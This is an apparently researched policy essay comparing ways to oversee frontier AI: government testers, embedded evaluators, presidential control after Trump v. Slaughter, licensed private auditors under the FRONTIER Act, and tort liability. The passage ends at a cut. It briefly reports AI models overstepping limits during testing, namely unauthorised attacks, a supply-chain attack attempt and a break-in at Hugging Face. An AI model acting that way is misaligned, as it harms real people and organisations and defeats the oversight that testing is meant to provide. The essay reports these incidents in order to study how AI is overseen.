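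Another worry is that UK AISI's testers could soften their findings to stay on good terms with the developers they work with closely. The institute has research agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere have promised to work with it under agreements with the British government. There is some evidence against this worry. On September 28, 2026, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Six weeks later, OpenAI still gave it GPT-6.2 Astra to test before release. But outsiders cannot tell whether the institute has toned down other reports or decided not to write them.

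Testing by a public agency can also cause harm. During a routine cyber test in 2026, AI agents at UK AISI took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute published an incident report, investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an attack through the software supply chain, and changed its security. Axios reported in July that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during safety testing elsewhere. More testers means more places where powerful models run without their usual safeguards, so an agency also needs the technical skill to secure its own systems.

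### Evaluators inside the companies

The hardest objection to UK AISI's approach is that companies can stop cooperating. If they did, the institute could still test their public products, with the safeguards on, and any model with downloadable weights. The institute estimates that these open models trail closed ones in hacking ability by roughly four to seven months, so testing them would help it follow the general trend but would come too late to decide whether a new closed model is safe to release.

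A bill in the United States would make access a legal duty. On December 2, 2026, Jacobs, her fellow Democrat Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence). It would place government evaluators inside the companies that develop frontier models. The sponsors' outline of November 19 also included compulsory safety frameworks, incident reports, more transparency, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. States could adopt stronger rules. Maloy said the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes to check their work". The bill is at an early stage, and the sponsors were still asking experts for comments on the text when the outline came out.

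Evaluators with a legal right to work on site at AI companies could write a harsh report without losing access to the next model. They could also start testing while a model was still being trained, instead of in the last few days before launch. The model could stay on the company's computers, which would avoid the risk of moving its weights to a government laboratory. As models' behavior becomes less informative, evaluators will increasingly need to see training records and models' internal workings, which developers rarely show to outsiders.

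Working inside a company also makes capture more likely. American bank supervisors have long stationed staff at the largest banks. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine its failings before the financial crisis. One supervisor told Beim's team that, within three weeks of starting the job, they had seen capture set in. That is one person's impression, but the pressure is easy to understand because embedded staff depend on the company's employees every day for information and help.

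The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long the inspectors it stations at nuclear power plants can stay at one site. AI evaluators could rotate too, and a separate team at the agency could repeat some of their tests. Rotation would be more disruptive in AI because each developer has its own tools and training methods, so an evaluator who had just learned one company's systems would soon have to learn another's.

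## The case for control by elected leaders

Even an evaluator who resists capture can only report what a model does. Someone else has to decide how to respond, and supporters of political control want that decision made by an official whom voters can remove from office.

UK AISI found that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network every time it tried. Releasing such a model helps people who defend networks as well as people who attack them. Holding it back costs the developer money and may let a foreign rival catch up. Deciding how much extra crime a country should risk for those benefits requires a value judgment, and skill in testing models doesn't give anyone a better claim to make it. If the head of an independent agency makes that judgment, millions of people have to live with a decision by someone they didn't elect and can't dismiss.

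National security makes the case stronger. A model that can attack foreign networks affects diplomacy and war, which democracies usually leave to elected leaders. A president may also see intelligence about other countries' models that a testing agency doesn't see.

Elections are a crude way to punish mistakes, though. Voters judge a president on dozens of issues at once, and they vote after the harm has happened. A president in a second term, like Donald Trump, can't run again, so voters can punish only his party. The argument works better as a claim about incentives, because a president who expects to be blamed for a disaster has a reason to listen to the testers beforehand.

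### Trump v. Slaughter

For more than a century, the US Congress limited the president's power to fire the leaders of some agencies so that those agencies would be more independent. The Supreme Court ended most of these limits on June 29, 2026, in a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law.

Five commissioners run the FTC for seven-year terms, and the law allowed a president to dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing them of any of these. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 ruling that upheld this same protection for FTC commissioners.

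The Supreme Court overruled that precedent by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president. Nobody can carry out every federal law alone, so the president needs officers, but they use the president's power and not their own. A president who can't dismiss them can't control how they use it or fairly answer for the results. When officials use power badly, Roberts wrote, the people should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". He found support in the laws of the first Congress, which assumed in 1789 that the president could dismiss the heads of departments. The 1935 Court had avoided this conclusion by describing the FTC's work as partly legislative and partly judicial. Roberts answered that the FTC makes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies, and that all three are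 executive work.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, pointed out that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had built agencies on the 1935 ruling. She also argued that an agency can be accountable even if the president cannot fire its head at will. Presidents often choose an agency's chair and influence its budget, and they could already dismiss a commissioner for neglecting the job. The FTC's priorities had shifted from one administration to the next even though its commissioners were protected from removal at will. If presidents had this much influence, removal protection gave the agency less independence than its supporters may have hoped.

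Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with Roberts but worried about the result. Congress had given these agencies the power to write rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it thought the president would not control them. Now a business out of favour with the White House might escape one agency only to face a new rule or a prosecution from another. An AI developer that had quarrelled with the president could face the same risk.

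### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

On the same day, the Court let the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, keep their removal protection. Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority both times. Trump had tried to fire one governor, Lisa Cook, in August 2025, after a housing official accused her of mortgage fraud. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Court voted five to four to let her stay in office while her lawsuit continues, because Trump had not given her proper notice of the charges and a chance to respond.

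The majority justified the different treatment largely by history, and Roberts treated the Federal Reserve as a successor to earlier banks. During the Revolutionary War, Congress printed so much money that the currency became almost worthless. It then chartered a bank outside its own control to restore confidence. The two national banks that followed also had private directors whom the president couldn't dismiss.

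An AI regulator has no such predecessor. Congress can't safely extend the central bank's protection to an AI regulator by housing it there, either, because the Supreme Court declined to endorse giving the bank new powers remote from monetary policy. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Sotomayor asked why the case for independence should stop at monetary policy, when Congress had also wanted regulators of nuclear safety and dangerous consumer goods to have some independence from the president.

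### What Congress can still build

Congress has lost one tool for designing an AI regulator but keeps several others.

| Design choice | Position after the ruling |
|---|---|
| Removal protection for the heads of an agency that makes rules, judges cases or sues | Almost certainly unconstitutional |
| Removal protection for the head of a body that only investigates and informs Congress | Possible |
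| Job protection for staff | Undecided |
| Fixed procedures and voting rules | Probably constitutional |
| A duty to publish test results | Probably constitutional, as a procedural rule |
| Placement in a particular department | Congress's choice |

A body that only tests models has the best chance of keeping a director whom the president can't freely fire. The Supreme Court distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may only help Congress to legislate. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) notes that agencies belonging to the legislative branch may fall outside the ruling. But if the body could order a developer to hand over a model, it would probably be using executive power. Congress may therefore have to choose between a tester with a protected director that depends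 on companies' consent and a tester that can compel access but whose director the president can fire.

The people who run the tests are mostly staff, whom civil service law normally protects from arbitrary dismissal. The Court left those protections alone, but Sotomayor warned that its reasoning could apply to them too. Gorsuch noted that the government had already moved "tens of thousands" more jobs into a category that lacks these protections. That category is for jobs that shape policy, and running tests does not fit that description well.

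Congress can also control how an agency works. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court has never questioned general rules about agency procedure. Congress could require a quorum, or a majority large enough to need at least one vote from the minority party. A president could still fire the minority members, as Trump did at the FTC, and leave the agency unable to act. That would block every new model if the law requires approval before release, but let every model through if the law requires the agency to step in to stop a release.

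A duty to publish test results by a fixed date would probably count as a procedural rule, though neither the justices nor the research service discussed one. Congress could also require the president to publish reasons for overruling a test, except for classified details. It can place the regulator in any department and require the Senate to confirm its head. The choice of department determines which cabinet secretary supervises the regulator, but it won't stop the president from firing the head. The ruling concerns the president's powers and doesn't bind the states, so New York can still protect the head of DIGIT from being fired.

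### Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

Trump has put the testing of frontier models under closer political control. He signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, after cancelling a signing planned for May 21. When he cancelled, he told reporters he didn't want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China, as PBS reported. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its wider release, and some industry officials wanted 14. Trump settled on 30. Some of his officials had talked of an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, but both versions ruled out compulsory licensing. Supporters of political control could fairly say that Trump did an elected leader's job by weighing speed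 against caution and taking public responsibility for the decision.

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), puts the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, acting for their departments, in charge of designing the tests and a voluntary framework for developers. The NSA's director uses a classified benchmark to decide which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it, and they choose those partners together with the government. The director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is only consulted, and the order does not mention CAISI.

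On August 4, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that, according to a White House official, the framework was complete by its deadline. CBS News (2026) reported on September 10 that the White House had still not released it, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported the same in November. The public therefore knows who had to design the framework, but not which agency runs it from day to day or what happens when a model does badly.

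Some of the secrecy is easy to defend. If the benchmark were public, developers could train their models on it and hostile governments could learn which abilities worry American officials. Companies also need confidentiality before they will hand over unreleased models, and the order provides for it. But the order gives no reason to hide the rest of the framework. The government could publish who decides, how long they have and what happens after a bad result without helping hackers.

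Critics think the secrecy gives the White House and its favoured companies too much power. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the order sets no criteria for choosing trusted partners and no limit on how long they may keep their privileged access. Large developers that are confident of their influence may prefer this to a law. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026) argues that developers can't really refuse to take part, because asking the government is the only way to find out whether a model is covered. Within weeks of the order, the Commerce Department had also shown that it could use export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models.

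Secrecy also undermines the main argument for political control. Voters can't punish a president for ignoring a test if they never learn about the test or its results.

Closeness to the president may still bring a testing body money and standing, and the Associated Press reported that some people expect this for CAISI. This is plausible because companies find it harder to refuse a voluntary request that the president backs. Political control also doesn't have to silence testers. UK AISI sits inside a ministry and publishes results that embarrass developers. But a president can also take money away, and Sotomayor listed the budget among the ways presidents influence agencies. The Federal Reserve avoids this by setting its own budget.

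### Why insulation can make a test more believable

People will believe a president's promise to act on the evidence only if the promise is hard to break. Before a test, a president can easily promise that a dangerous model will never reach the market. After the test, the model may be worth billions, its developer may be a political ally, and a Chinese rival may be about to release something similar. Observers can foresee these pressures, so they doubt the promise from the start, even if the president means it.

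Governments face the same problem when they promise low inflation and are then tempted to print money when they need it. Alexander Hamilton, the first Treasury secretary, warned that mere suspicion of political manipulation would destroy confidence in a national bank. The Supreme Court agreed that the Federal Reserve needs to look independent as well as be independent. If a president could fire a governor over any alleged misstep, it reasoned, the governor would think about that when voting. The same threat would be on a tester's mind when writing a report.

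Suppose that, in the earlier example of 1,000 models, officials secretly turn one in three of the competent tester's 90 fails into a pass. Another 30 unsafe models then pass, and the chance that a passed model is unsafe rises from 1.1% to 4.3%, the same as when observers can't tell whether the tester is competent or weak. Observers who suspect such interference will discount a pass just as heavily, even if it never happens.

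If the tester published every result, observers could tell which models had really passed, and the risk for those models would return to 1.1%. The president could still release a model that had failed, but everyone would know it had failed. Publication could therefore provide much of the benefit of insulation while leaving the decision to an elected leader. It can't provide the full benefit, because a director who fears dismissal may soften a report before publishing it.

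Political control may also make trust in the testers depend on who won the last election. Gibson Dunn expects policy to swing more between presidents after the ruling. In Pew's polls, the two parties traded places in their doubts about government regulation of AI after Trump replaced Biden. If people see the testers as the president's own staff, the testers' credibility will probably also change with the presidency.

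### Capture and drift behind legal protection

Insulating regulators from elected leaders can protect the wrong people. William Humphrey, the commissioner whose dismissal led to the 1935 ruling, was a former Republican congressman with close ties to lumber companies that the FTC had investigated. Gorsuch suggests that he owed the job more to party loyalty than to expertise. Franklin Roosevelt won the presidency in 1932 and wanted a very different economic policy, but Humphrey had about five years left in his term and refused to resign. The Court later ruled that the law had protected him. Supporters of political control have cases like this in mind, though one commissioner doesn't show how often this happens.

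Legal protection also leaves other political pressures in place. Roberts argued that an agency outside the president's control tends to come more under Congress's influence. Companies can lobby members of Congress, but they can also lobby a president, and if the president controls the agency, they may need to win over only one office.

It is also harder to tell when an insulated AI regulator has drifted from its task than when a central bank has. Anyone can compare a central bank's promises with published inflation figures, but there is no similar figure for how many AI disasters a regulator has prevented. The public might not notice if the regulator became too lenient, or so cautious that it blocked useful models for little gain in safety.

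Voters who lose patience with an insulated body can still get rid of it. In 1832 President Andrew Jackson vetoed a bill to renew the charter of the Second Bank of the United States. He accused the bank of making the rich richer, and he then easily won re-election. The country had no central bank for most of the next 80 years and went through five ruinous financial panics, which the Supreme Court blamed in significant part on Jackson's campaign against the bank.

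## The case for private auditors licensed by the state

Supporters of licensed private auditors want government to decide how safe an AI model must be and to let competing firms work out how to check. Oversight by elected leaders or by protected officials would instead keep the testing inside government.

A private firm can pay engineers close to what AI developers pay and charge the developers for it. It can replace an outdated test without waiting for a new budget or law. Several firms can also try different methods at once. Relying on one test builder is risky, as UK AISI found when two models beat its Zero Energy network every time. The state can withdraw the licence of an auditor that does poor work while the others continue, but a country with a single testing agency has no substitute while it fixes that agency.

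Private auditors are also less subject to presidential control. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, a US president can dismiss the head of almost any federal regulator, but not a private firm's staff. The president would still control the official who grants and revokes the auditors' licences.

### How a regulatory market would work

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic have worked out this idea in the most detail. They first applied it to AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argue that current AI regulation has a technical weakness and a democratic one. The technical weakness is that officials can't quickly turn a goal such as fairness into something an engineer can measure. Governments therefore leave the details to private standards bodies, whose committees consist mostly of engineers from the companies that will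 use the standards. The democratic weakness is that these committee members make political choices without answering to voters. The public can't easily read the standards, either. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for the 14 AI standards that ISO, the international standards organisation, had produced by summer 2022, and the licence forbade them to share the documents.

Their solution works in five steps:

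1. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve this outcome.
3. The law makes every company in the industry hire and pay a licensed regulator. Companies can choose between them and switch.
4. The private regulator sets requirements for its clients, monitors them and can fine them, using authority from its contract and from the government.
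5. The government checks how each private regulator's clients perform. It can suspend, restrict or revoke the licence of a regulator that falls short.

Companies pay the fines in this system. A private regulator that fails at its job risks losing its licence, and therefore all its business.

Private regulators are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency but not on leniency, since all of them must achieve the same outcome. Hadfield and Clark hope this competition will lead investors to fund regulatory technology as they already fund AI. They also expect the market to be global. A private regulator could hold licences in several countries, each with its own goals, and a developer could then satisfy most of those countries by dealing with one firm.

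The system works best when the government can observe the outcome, as it can with car accidents. AI catastrophes are too rare for officials to judge an auditor by counting them. Suppose that a good auditor's clients each have a 0.1% chance of causing one in any year, and a bad auditor's clients a 1% chance. With five clients over ten years, the good auditor has a 95% chance of a clean record, but the bad one still has a 61% chance. An observer who started with even odds that the auditor was good should be only about 61% sure of it after a clean decade.

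Hadfield and Clark's plan for frontier models depends on expert judgment. Developers would have to hire a licensed red-teaming company, which would attack their model to find its weaknesses. A government panel would grant licences only to companies whose work "warrants high confidence" that a model won't help terrorists make biological weapons. The panel would decide what counts as high confidence and refine the requirement as it learned more. This could work, but the panel would need experts who can tell good red teaming from bad, though fewer than the government would need if it ran every test itself.

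Hadfield and Clark also doubt that public employees will invent good regulatory technology, saying that this is "just not what the public sector is good at". UK AISI, with its cyber ranges and its widely used Inspect software, is a counterexample. Their argument may hold better for governments that can't attract staff able to do such work.

### Verification organisations in the states

Fathom, a nonprofit, has promoted a version of this model to policymakers across the United States under the name "independent verification organisations". It says philanthropists fund it and that it accepts no corporate donations, including from AI developers. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece by a Fathom staff member, describes bills, studies and pilots "from California to Connecticut".

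One early attempt was California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. In its first version, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer with a certificate would have had a stronger defence against lawsuits over harm. That would have given developers a reason to volunteer for checks, but a lenient certifier could have weakened the case of someone a model had injured. The framework that California enacted in September 2026 gives verification organisations an advisory role.

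### What an auditor would check

An auditor can ask whether a developer followed its own safety framework, or whether that framework is good enough. The auditor can mostly answer the first question from records and interviews, but answering the second requires a view of how much risk is acceptable. A developer could easily pass the first kind of audit by writing a framework too vague to violate.

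This matters for SB 53, California's frontier AI law, because developers write the frameworks themselves. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues lists the level of detail in these frameworks among the choices that will shape the law's effect for years. It presents the law mainly as a way to produce evidence, since legislating too early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. But disclosures are useful as evidence only if someone can verify them, and the report concludes that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

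Governments and AI developers both recruit the people who could do this work. Since contributing to the report, one of its writers has joined the California office that collects incident reports under SB 53, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Auditors who recruit from the same pool will find it hard to avoid hiring people with past or future ties to the developers they check.

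*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, describes a rigorous audit as one that covers the whole organisation, not just a finished model. Auditors would need deep, secure and timely access to information, and they would keep checking as risks changed.

The institute also proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The first resembles the limited outside tests that developers already commission. At the fourth, auditors would check continuously, and their findings should hold up even if the developer tried to deceive them.

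Suppose a developer claims that its staff never use a new model before it has passed its safety tests. A basic audit might consist of reading the policy and interviewing managers. A more thorough auditor would compare the test dates with records of when people used the model. The most demanding auditor would allow for the possibility that someone had altered those records, and would collect evidence in a way the developer couldn't control.

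All three auditors might report that they found no violation, but the third report would be much stronger evidence. Publishing the level with the result would show outsiders how hard the auditor had looked, though not how skilled the auditor was.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal plan is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026. It was still in committee in September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*). The bill as introduced has three tiers, with more outside checking for bigger developers (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

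| Type of developer | Threshold | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | No compulsory audit |
| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Yearly audit of whether it follows its own framework |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Also continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

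The yearly audit doesn't require a licensed auditor, but the auditor must have relevant expertise. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the audit's result.

The licensed organisation must judge whether a very large developer's framework and practices are adequate, and it can demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. To get a licence, it must submit its methods to a new under secretary of commerce and show that it is independent of the AI industry. At least every six months, it reports to the under secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer then has 14 days to say how it will fix any problems, and the organisation has another seven days to say whether the plan is adequate. If the organisation concludes that new information undermines an earlier clean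 report, it must send a correction within a week. It must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary, who could order a halt.

An organisation can lose its licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it can show that it reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer's failure to act was to blame. This gives it a strong reason to report problems in writing. Developers that break the rules face fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

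But someone harmed in a catastrophe could rarely sue the organisation that missed the danger. The bill gives licensed organisations immunity except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which a victim would have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence". Without some protection, one disaster could bankrupt an auditor, and few firms might enter the business. With this immunity, though, the courts could do little about a careless auditor, which leaves the under secretary as the main check.

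### Where the bill departs from the theory

The FRONTIER Act leaves private organisations with a political decision that Hadfield and Clark wanted government to make. It counts a developer's precautions as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Suppose that a model would probably speed up medical research but had a 1 in 10,000 chance of enabling a deadly attack. Skill in testing can help an auditor estimate the benefit and the risk, but not decide how to weigh them against each other. The under secretary could write rules on this, but otherwise a private firm would decide.

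Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for keeping detailed technical standards out of the law, so that methods can change with the technology. That is a good reason to leave the methods open, but a much weaker one for leaving open how much risk the public should bear.

The market may also be too small for real competition. Hadfield and Clark want enough business to support several private regulators, and companies that can switch between them fairly easily. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the top tier contains roughly five companies. If three private regulators shared five clients as evenly as possible, each would have one or two, and losing one would take away at least half of this work. A client that important could put heavy pressure on its auditor, and the evidence from other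 industries on how paid auditors behave is a serious concern for this model.

The bill would have Congress's audit office report every year on the number, capacity and independence of the verification organisations. The biggest developers would not have to hire one until a year after the first organisation with room for a client gets its licence, so they would never have to if no firm qualified.

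### Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act

Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026. His announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, promised oversight of the most advanced and most dangerous AI development. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had said he saw promise in "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" who would evaluate risks and report them. He wanted a law to require such monitors at all AI companies, because the industry's record on social media had convinced him that technology companies can't regulate themselves.

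Permanent monitors would see more than an auditor who reports twice a year. They could be public employees, like the evaluators in the SAFE AI Act, or work for a licensed private firm. Private monitors would face the same daily pressure to get along with the company as the bank supervisors in New York did, and their employer would also risk losing its contract.

### The White House accord

The Trump administration has taken up outside auditing without licensing the auditors. On September 29, 2026, it announced an accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

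The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on December 3. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, each company has until the end of 2026 to set up an internal safety team and bring in an outside auditor. By then, each will also announce how it plans to introduce controls that, among other things, stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for these controls are due by January 31, 2027, and an independent committee of each company's board will "aim" to meet by that date to review compliance.

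Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The commitments that have dates also don't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what the auditor may see or who will read the findings. The auditors may start a month before there are any minimum standards to check against, and the companies will set those standards themselves. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring a consultancy with little experience of testing AI.

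| | Regulatory market | FRONTIER Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what is safe enough | Government | Verification organisation, applying a broad legal test | Company |
| Who approves the auditor | Government | Commerce Department | Not specified |
| Who hires the auditor | Company | Company | Company |
| Penalty for a bad auditor | Loss of licence | Loss of licence | Not specified |

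The accord may still help build an auditing industry, because six rich customers now need auditors within weeks. Auditors who gain access and experience this way would be better prepared for a later law. But critics had objected to such voluntary arrangements even before the accord. In a September 16 letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others argued that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI, 2026). They wanted binding government standards and compulsory, independent audits.

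### Distrust of regulators or lack of capacity

Supporters of private auditing mostly argue that governments lack capacity. Hadfield and Clark think that governments can't hire or innovate fast enough, and King worries that technical rules in a statute would go out of date. The other common reason is distrust of companies. Fathom complains in an opinion piece that the public depends on what developers choose to reveal, and both Schiff and the Senate letter oppose letting companies police themselves. None of them argues mainly that officials are dishonest. Hadfield and Clark do say that testers must be independent for governments and the public to trust their reports, but they mean independent of developers.

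The bills also fit this explanation. The FRONTIER Act lets an official choose the auditors, review what developers black out in public reports and demand extra assessments at any time. Legislators who deeply distrusted officials would be unlikely to allow this. An earlier draft from June 2026 would have put CAISI in charge of licensing. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* says the draft authorised $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, so the draft's sponsors evidently expected to need a stronger public body alongside the private ones.

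Public distrust may have made the idea easier to promote, since Americans tell pollsters they prefer independent experts to the government. Industry support has probably helped more. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September that a top OpenAI executive had endorsed compulsory outside reviews. Developers stand to gain from the FRONTIER Act because its sponsors also promise them "a single, clear national standard", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*.

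Neither distrust of officials nor lack of capacity explains the White House accord very well. The federal government already had a testing centre and could have licensed the auditors, or at least said who qualifies. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the announcement to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

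## The case for courts and liability

*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the Trump administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. Under this approach, nobody has to approve a model before release, but a developer decides how much to spend on testing knowing that it may have to pay for any harm. The public doesn't have to trust a government tester, because the developer judges the risk with its own money at stake.

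Courts don't need a permanent staff of testers, because each side hires experts to argue before the judge and jury. A court's job is also easier than a tester's in one way, because the court hears the case after someone has used a model to help break into a hospital's network, while the tester has to predict whether the model could help someone do that.

Lawsuits can also force developers to disclose documents. During discovery, a stage of American lawsuits, each side can demand the other's relevant records and question its staff under oath. A developer that ignored its engineers' warnings may have to hand over the emails that contain them.

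Courts may be harder to capture than regulators. A company can spend years cultivating the same few regulators, but it can't be sure which judge will hear its next case, and it meets each jury only once. Federal judges serve for life, and a president can't dismiss them. Any victim can sue, so a company can't escape a claim by winning over one official. A victim who wins also receives the damages, whereas a fine usually goes to the government.

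How much a court has to understand depends on the type of liability. Under a negligence rule, victims must show that the developer took less care than a reasonable company would have, so the court has to learn what good safety work looks like. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. American courts already apply strict liability to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* that they should do the same for advanced AI, because nobody can fully remove the risk it creates for digital infrastructure.

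In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, Kahn (2026) warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI and push AI companies into their customers' markets. Both effects are plausible, because a developer that gives its weights away can't control how people use them, and one that is liable for its customers' mistakes may prefer to make its customers' products itself.

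### Shavell's four conditions

The economist Steven Shavell worked out when a society should rely on lawsuits and when it should regulate. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four conditions:

- Knowledge: liability works better if companies know more than the regulator about the risk and how to reduce it, because it leaves the decision to them.
- Ability to pay: regulation works better if the harm could exceed everything the company owns.
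- Escape from suit: regulation works better if victims may never sue, perhaps because they can't tell who harmed them.
- Administrative cost: liability is often cheaper, because courts act only after harm has happened, while a regulator has to check careful companies as well.

Developers usually know more about their own models than any government does, which favours liability. But a public tester can compare rival companies' models and may have classified knowledge about weapons. Administrative cost matters less for frontier AI than for most industries, because a regulator would have only a few developers to check.

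The other two conditions favour regulation. Suppose a $30 million precaution would cut the chance of a $10 billion harm from 1% to 0.5%. It would reduce the expected harm from $100 million to $50 million, saving society more than it costs. A company that would have to pay the full $10 billion would also save $50 million in expected damages, so it would take the precaution. A company that could pay only $4 billion before going bankrupt would save just $20 million, so it would do better to skip the precaution.

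A company that might escape a lawsuit has a similar reason to skip it.

| Most the company could pay | Chance that it has to pay after the harm | Expected saving from the $30 million precaution | Worth taking for the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 100% | $50 million | Yes |
| $4 billion | 100% | $20 million | No |
| $10 billion | 50% | $25 million | No |
| $8 billion | 70% | $28 million | No |

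In the last row, the company could pay most of the damages and would probably have to, but the two small gaps together are enough to change its decision. (A real company would also lose customers after a disaster, which gives it another reason to be careful.)

Liability is weakest for the catastrophes that worry government testers most, because even the largest AI developers couldn't pay for them. Investors value these companies at hundreds of billions of dollars, so the companies could pay for a $10 billion harm but not for a pandemic. David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. A developer that sold everything it had for $500 billion would cover about 3% of that.

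Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concludes that it is usually best to combine regulation with liability. Regulators set a minimum standard that even companies with few assets to lose must meet, and liability gives other companies a reason to do more when they know of risks the regulator has missed.

### Making companies pay for catastrophes in advance

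Compulsory insurance could close part of the gap. An insurer covering the full $10 billion would have to charge at least $100 million without the precaution and $50 million with it, so even the poorer company would take the precaution. This works only if the insurer has testers skilled enough to check what the company has done and enough money to pay the claim. No insurer could cover a $16 trillion pandemic.

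Courts could also award punitive damages, meaning damages above the victim's actual loss, for small accidents that could easily have been catastrophic. Weil proposed this in a 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Weil (2026) argues in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* that the law should change to make AI companies liable for catastrophic risks.

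Suppose that minor accidents are 100 times as common as the $10 billion catastrophe and that the precaution halves both. The poorer company would leave $6 billion of the catastrophe unpaid. If courts added a hundredth of this, $60 million, to the damages for each minor accident, the company would expect to pay an extra $60 million without the precaution and $30 million with it. The precaution would then save the company $30 million on top of the $20 million it already saves, and the total of $50 million is exactly what the precaution is worth to society. But the court has to know that minor accidents are 100 times as common, and estimating that number takes a lot of technical knowledge.

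### Whether courts or regulators are easier to subvert

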